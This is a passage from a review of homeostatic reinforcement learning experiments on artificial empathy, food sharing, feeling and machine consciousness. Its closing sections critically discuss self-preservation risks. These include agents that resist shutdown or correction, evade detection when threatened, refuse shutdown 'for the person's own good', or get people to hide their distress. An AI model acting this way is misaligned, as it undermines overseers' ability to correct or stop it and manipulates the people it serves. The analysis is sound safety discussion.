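In the older wording, which is still in the preprint's listing, self-regulation "confers benefits under certain conditions", homeostatic learners have "superior abilities" when the rate of shift changes, and the design illustrates the advantage of having "skin in the game" for improving "fluid intelligence". In the conference version, vulnerability "can confer some benefits" and the learners are "resilient" to changing rates of shift. This version drops "fluid intelligence", which was too broad a term for relearning which of ten labels goes with which picture.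 The newer wording also fits the seasonal runs better, since a learning rate that stays high through calm periods may well make a network resilient without making it superior to one with a well-chosen constant rate.

Both abstracts keep the statement that accurate recognition is "desirable to the agent itself". The experiments tested this part of the argument least, because every learner that checked its changes before accepting them also used its own classifications to choose the direction of those changes.

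Nobody seems to have published an independent replication, with or without the missing controls. The work required is unlikely to be the reason, since the network is small, both datasets are free to download, and the coin-toss control would require changing only the rule that picks the direction.

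## Later agents with needs, 2023 to 2026, and the question of feeling

After 2022 the work moved from classifiers to simulated agents that eat and can starve, and its stated aim changed from adaptability to empathy. *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, July 2023), which Man and Damasio co-wrote with eight others, makes the case for this change. It argues that research on artificial empathy has concentrated on working out what others feel and performing a suitable response, and has overlooked affect, in which another's state changes one's own. The paper contends that this omission promotes sociopathic behaviour, and that only an artificially vulnerable AI can be fully empathic.

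In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, written for the University of Southern California, Crable (2026) explains that human sociopaths can learn to respond to other people's emotions purely intellectually and still do harm. Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI must plan and act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

This argument requires that other people's states affect the machine and that the machine have a state of its own that can go badly. The experiments that followed tested the first requirement much more thoroughly than the second.

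### Reward as a fall in drive

Naoto Yoshida of Kyoto University ran the experiments with Man, who now works at the company Feeling Machines. They used homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced in 2011. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents it as a theory of how animals learn to keep themselves alive and why they make some choices that look irrational if one ignores their internal state.

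In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides what each outcome is worth. Here its worth depends on the agent's condition. The drive, D, measures how far the agent's internal state is from its preferred state, and the reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

r_{t+1} = β(D_t − D_{t+1})

β is a positive constant that sets the scale. A meal is worth a lot to a hungry agent and little to a full one, and its value can be negative if overeating raises the drive.

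Over a whole run, these rewards mostly cancel out, because an agent that goes hungry and then recovers loses and regains the same amount. Hunger lowers the agent's total reward only because the agent discounts future rewards. In these experiments a reward counts for 1 per cent less with each step of delay, so the reward for recovering never quite makes up for the earlier loss. The agent therefore does best by keeping its drive low throughout, but once the drive is as low as it can go, staying alive brings no further reward.

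### Sharing food

Brown capuchin monkeys sometimes share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, turned this into a small simulated game between two agents, each with either High or Low energy. A High agent becomes Low with probability 0.1 at each step and stays Low until it gets food. One agent, the Possessor, has the food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to the other agent, the Partner. The Partner can't act. The run ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

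The drive of a state is −ln P*, where P* expresses how desirable the state is: 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. This gives

D(High) = −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05

D(Low) = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00

Going from Low to High therefore lowers an agent's drive by about 2.94. Feeding a hungry Partner is worth 1.47 to a Possessor that counts half of the Partner's drive as its own, and nothing to one that counts none of it. The table shows the benefit of each choice over the next step, leaving out β and any later effects. Eating has some value even for a High agent, because it removes the 10 per cent risk of becoming Low.

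| Possessor | Partner | Eat | Pass, if coupled | Pass, if uncoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0 |
| High | Low | 0.29 | 1.47 | 0 |
| Low | High | 2.94 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Low | Low | 2.94 | 1.47 | 0 |

Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor 20 times in each of four conditions:

- with no empathy, it sensed only its own energy;
- with cognitive empathy, it also saw the Partner's energy;
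- with affective empathy, it did not see the Partner's energy, but its drive became D = D_self + 0.5 D_partner;
- with full empathy, it had both the view of the Partner and the combined drive.

Sharing arose only in the affective and full conditions, where both agents often survived for long periods, up to the 2,000-step limit. In the other two conditions, the Possessor rarely passed food. A Partner that starts High and never gets food lasts about 20 steps on average.

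The affective Possessor passed food very often, apparently to be safe, since it could not tell when the Partner was hungry. The full Possessor was more selective, passing more often when the Partner was Low. This fits the table, where passing is the better choice only when the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low.

Yoshida and Man had worked out beforehand that an uncoupled Possessor should always eat. The simulations confirmed this and showed that coupled agents could learn to share. But the researchers wrote the coupling itself into the drive rather than having the agents learn it, and they chose its weight of 0.5, the only value they report testing. The values in the table imply that any weight above 0.1 should make a well-fed Possessor feed a hungry Partner, and that a weight above 1 should make it feed the Partner before itself.

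The result also depends on how the reward works. A well-fed Possessor receives zero reward per step, so it loses nothing when the Partner's death ends the run for both. If each step survived had brought a positive reward, an uncoupled agent that could see its Partner might well have learned to feed it. The experiment therefore shows that this form of need does not lead to sharing, though other forms of self-interest might.

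### Agents that move and get hurt

In a second task, the Possessor moves along a row of five positions, with food at one end and the Partner trapped at the other. Energy is now a continuous quantity with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step, and a meal adds 0.1, enough for about 33 steps. Delivering food and returning takes ten actions, so the Possessor has time to feed both.

In a third task, both agents move around a field, and either can collect food, eat it or pass it. An agent whose energy drops below −0.7 cannot move, and the run ends if its energy falls below −1. Accidents also immobilize agents, with a probability of 0.0005 per step. Energy falls by 0.001 per step here, so after an accident the other agent has about 300 steps to bring food.

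Only the third task makes the agents vulnerable. In the first two, a hungry Possessor can get food as easily as a full one until the run ends. In all three tasks, however, agents helped only when their drives were coupled. In one recorded sequence from the field, an agent fetches food for its immobile partner, which can then move again.

The uncoupled agents in the field had some selfish reason to help, because each might need rescuing later. But accidents were rare and the agents discounted the future steeply, so an agent's next accident, 2,000 steps away on average, counted only about 5 per cent as much as an immediate one. The task was therefore a poor test of whether mutual dependence alone can produce care.

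### Reading a partner's state

In these tasks the simulator gave the Possessor the Partner's exact energy. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, replaced this value with a signal closer to a facial expression. A fixed, randomly generated network turns each agent's internal state into five numbers that the other agent can observe. The Possessor uses its own energy and expression to train a second network, the decoder, to estimate energy from expression. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression and adds half of the Partner's estimated drive to its own.

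This worked in both the food-sharing game and the row of five positions. In the row, runs with a trained decoder lasted about 2,150 steps on average with affective empathy and 2,600 to 2,800 with full empathy. Runs with cognitive empathy alone lasted about 350. A Partner that starts at the set point and never eats would last 333 steps, so Possessors with only cognitive empathy hardly fed their Partners.

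An untrained decoder also helped in the row, which surprised the experimenters. Runs lasted about 1,600 steps with affective empathy and 1,100 to 1,200 with full empathy. Yoshida and Man suggest the continuous energy scale may be responsible but leave the question open. A likely mechanism is that even random networks of this kind tend to turn larger inputs into larger outputs. The estimated drive would then rise as the Partner moved away from its set point, which is roughly the signal the Possessor needs. Training clearly helped with full empathy, but with affective empathy the confidence intervals for trained and untrained decoders overlap.

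The decoder relies on both agents expressing their states in exactly the same way. That may be roughly true of two monkeys, but a robot has no human-like hunger or tiredness, so a decoder trained on the robot's own expressions could easily misread a person's.

The decoder is also the only part of these experiments in which an agent's own state helps it care for another. None of the conditions removed the Possessor's own drive. A helper that needed no food, and whose only drive was the Partner's, would pass food at every step, and the Partner would never go hungry. The experiments therefore support the claim that another's state has to affect the agent's motivation, but not the 2023 claim that the agent must itself be vulnerable.

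### The 2022 result in later work

Both of Yoshida and Man's papers cite the 2019 proposal, but neither cites *Need is All You Need* or uses its changing learning rate. The later experiment closest to concept shift is in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (2025), by Yoshida alone. Its agent either looks for food in one of three places or rests. The right place supplies food 90 per cent of the time, but which place is right changes with probability 0.01 per step. The agent uses 0.05 units of energy per step and gains 0.12 from a meal, and it dies if its energy goes more than one unit from the set point. An agent that starts at the set point has about 20 steps to find food.

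Yoshida kept the network's weights fixed during the survival tests, so the agent could adapt only through a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. Over 20 trials, agents that sensed only their current energy did not survive long. Agents that also received their last action did much better, especially when they had the last four energy readings instead of one. A standard design that received its last reward directly learned most efficiently.

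*Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) uses the 2022 idea more directly. It describes an agent with a variable called stress. When stress rises too far above its set point, the learning rate increases so that the agent can correct the behaviour that caused the stress. Unlike the 2022 homeostat, this design has a set point, and its learning rate should fall again if stress falls in calm periods.

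*Can a Dynamic Internal Field Govern a Transformer's Cognition?* (2026) cites the 2022 result as evidence that internal variables linked to vulnerability help a system adapt. It adds a regulated internal state to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its tests refuted one hypothesis, that letting this state select its own dynamics would improve accuracy.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, also cite the 2022 paper in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), but they report no experiments. They argue that an agent whose body can wear out and die has to keep its future options open. They call this capacity to influence the future "empowerment", and it drops to zero when the agent dies. They argue that preserving it over a long life requires generalization, because the agent needs an understanding of causes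 that carries over to new situations. They also argue that it leads to care, because other agents can enlarge or destroy the agent's options, which makes it worthwhile to protect those agents.

The argument about generalization resembles the one made in 2019. The argument about care is weaker because it applies only where agents depend on each other. A machine that could manage without people would have little reason of this kind to protect them. The paper calls the food-sharing result the most directly relevant to its account of care, but the designers added the care in that experiment.

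In the subtitle of *Learning as Homeostasis*, Rahman and Ottoborgo (2026) promise to go "beyond the optimization paradigm". Yoshida and Man's agents remain within it, since they learn by maximizing a reward like any other reinforcement learner.

### Could such an agent feel anything?

Damasio thinks that a computer that could sense its own homeostatic deviations would be on the way to having feelings. Taken literally, this already applies to the Possessor in the row of five positions. Its network receives its energy reading at every step, and because its set point is zero, that reading is its deviation. Few people would think that a small network with this one input has begun to feel hunger.

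Damasio could reply that in his theory body and nervous system act on each other, as when hunger impairs the brain that registers it. The later agents' networks receive an energy reading, but low energy never changes how the networks work. In the 2022 classifier, the learning rate changes the network but is not an input to it. An agent whose internal state was both an input to its network and an influence on how the network works would be a better test of Damasio's idea, and it does not look hard to build.

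Yoshida's foraging experiment comes closest to showing what a feeling might be useful for. If an animal's feelings track how well it is regulating itself, an agent's last reward is a crude equivalent, because it measures whether the drive has just risen or fallen. Agents that received this reward as an input learned more efficiently than agents that had to infer it from their energy readings. Yoshida suggests that the conscious experience of reward may help people learn in a similar way. The experiment shows that the information is useful, whether or not the agents feel anything.

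A more basic objection is that all of this regulation is simulated. When the Partner starves, a number reaches −1 and the computer keeps running. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, by the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), gives this objection a theoretical basis. Seth disputes the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. On this view, an agent could have a perfect energy model and still not be conscious. But Seth does not rule out artificial consciousness, and thinks it becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

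One reply accepts that life matters but questions whether only organisms have the relevant features. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google go further, holding that "life is inherently computational", a view that Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* contrasts with Seth's. If they are right, calling an agent's life "simulated" is a much weaker objection, because living might be more like adding, which a simulated calculator really does, than like burning, which a simulated fire does not do.

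Even then, what the program computes would matter. An organism uses energy to rebuild the parts that obtain its energy. The Possessor's program subtracts 0.003 at each step and sometimes adds 0.1, but it rebuilds nothing. A robot that had to find power and repair its own damage would address more of Seth's concern and be closer to the soft-bodied machines that Man and Damasio proposed in 2019. Experiments since 2019 have moved towards richer behaviour but not towards such a body.

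If a machine of this kind had feelings, some would be bad by design, since its drive is meant to rise when things go wrong. *Artificial consciousness*, a review of ethical AI, reports a proposal to halt research on artificial consciousness until 2050 because such machines might suffer. The research aims to build something that would raise this worry, though the trapped Partner does not, because it has no network at all.

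### Should a machine want to survive?

Critics of the 2019 proposal worried about machines that act to preserve themselves. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that such an agent "might resist shutdown or correction", but they answer that a machine powerful enough to reshape the world, with no stake in it, may be more dangerous. They also think vulnerable machines may accept correction more readily because they share some of our priorities.

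Their own account of caution makes this harder to believe. They want agents to avoid irreversible actions, which would be a useful restraint on a powerful system. But they also treat an agent's death as infinitely irreversible from its own point of view, even if someone outside could restore it. An agent that learned this caution well would have a strong reason to avoid being switched off. Crable similarly notes that threatening existing AI systems with shutdown could encourage them to evade detection.

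Homeostasis has one safety advantage over ordinary reward. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that homeostatic goals are bounded, because too much of a good thing is as harmful as too little. The Possessor in the row of five positions, for example, has no reason to hoard food inside itself, because overeating can end the run just as starvation can. The 2025 embodiment paper gives up some of this advantage by having agents maximize empowerment, a goal that sets no point at which an agent has enough control over its future.

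Since 2023, the main answer to the critics has been that empathy would restrain a self-preserving machine. The food-sharing results partly support the critics, because self-preservation alone produced no restraint and no help. They also show that agents act on concern for others when designers add it. But at a weight of 0.5, the coupled agent still favors itself. When both agents are hungry and there is one portion of food, eating it is worth 2.94 and passing it is worth 1.47. A machine with this weighting would yield to a person only if the person stood to lose more than twice as much as the machine did.

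A higher weight would change that balance but would not make the machine obedient. The Possessor responds to the Partner's hunger, but a person who wants to switch off a robot may not be hungry, hurt or distressed. A machine that responded only to the person's condition might even refuse to shut down, for the person's own good.

A machine that relies on people's expressions to detect distress poses another risk. In Yoshida and Man's experiment, the Partner's expression always reflects its energy, so the Possessor can improve the expression only by feeding the Partner. But people can smile while unhappy, so a machine rewarded when it detects less distress could learn to make them hide their distress, which may be easier than relieving it.
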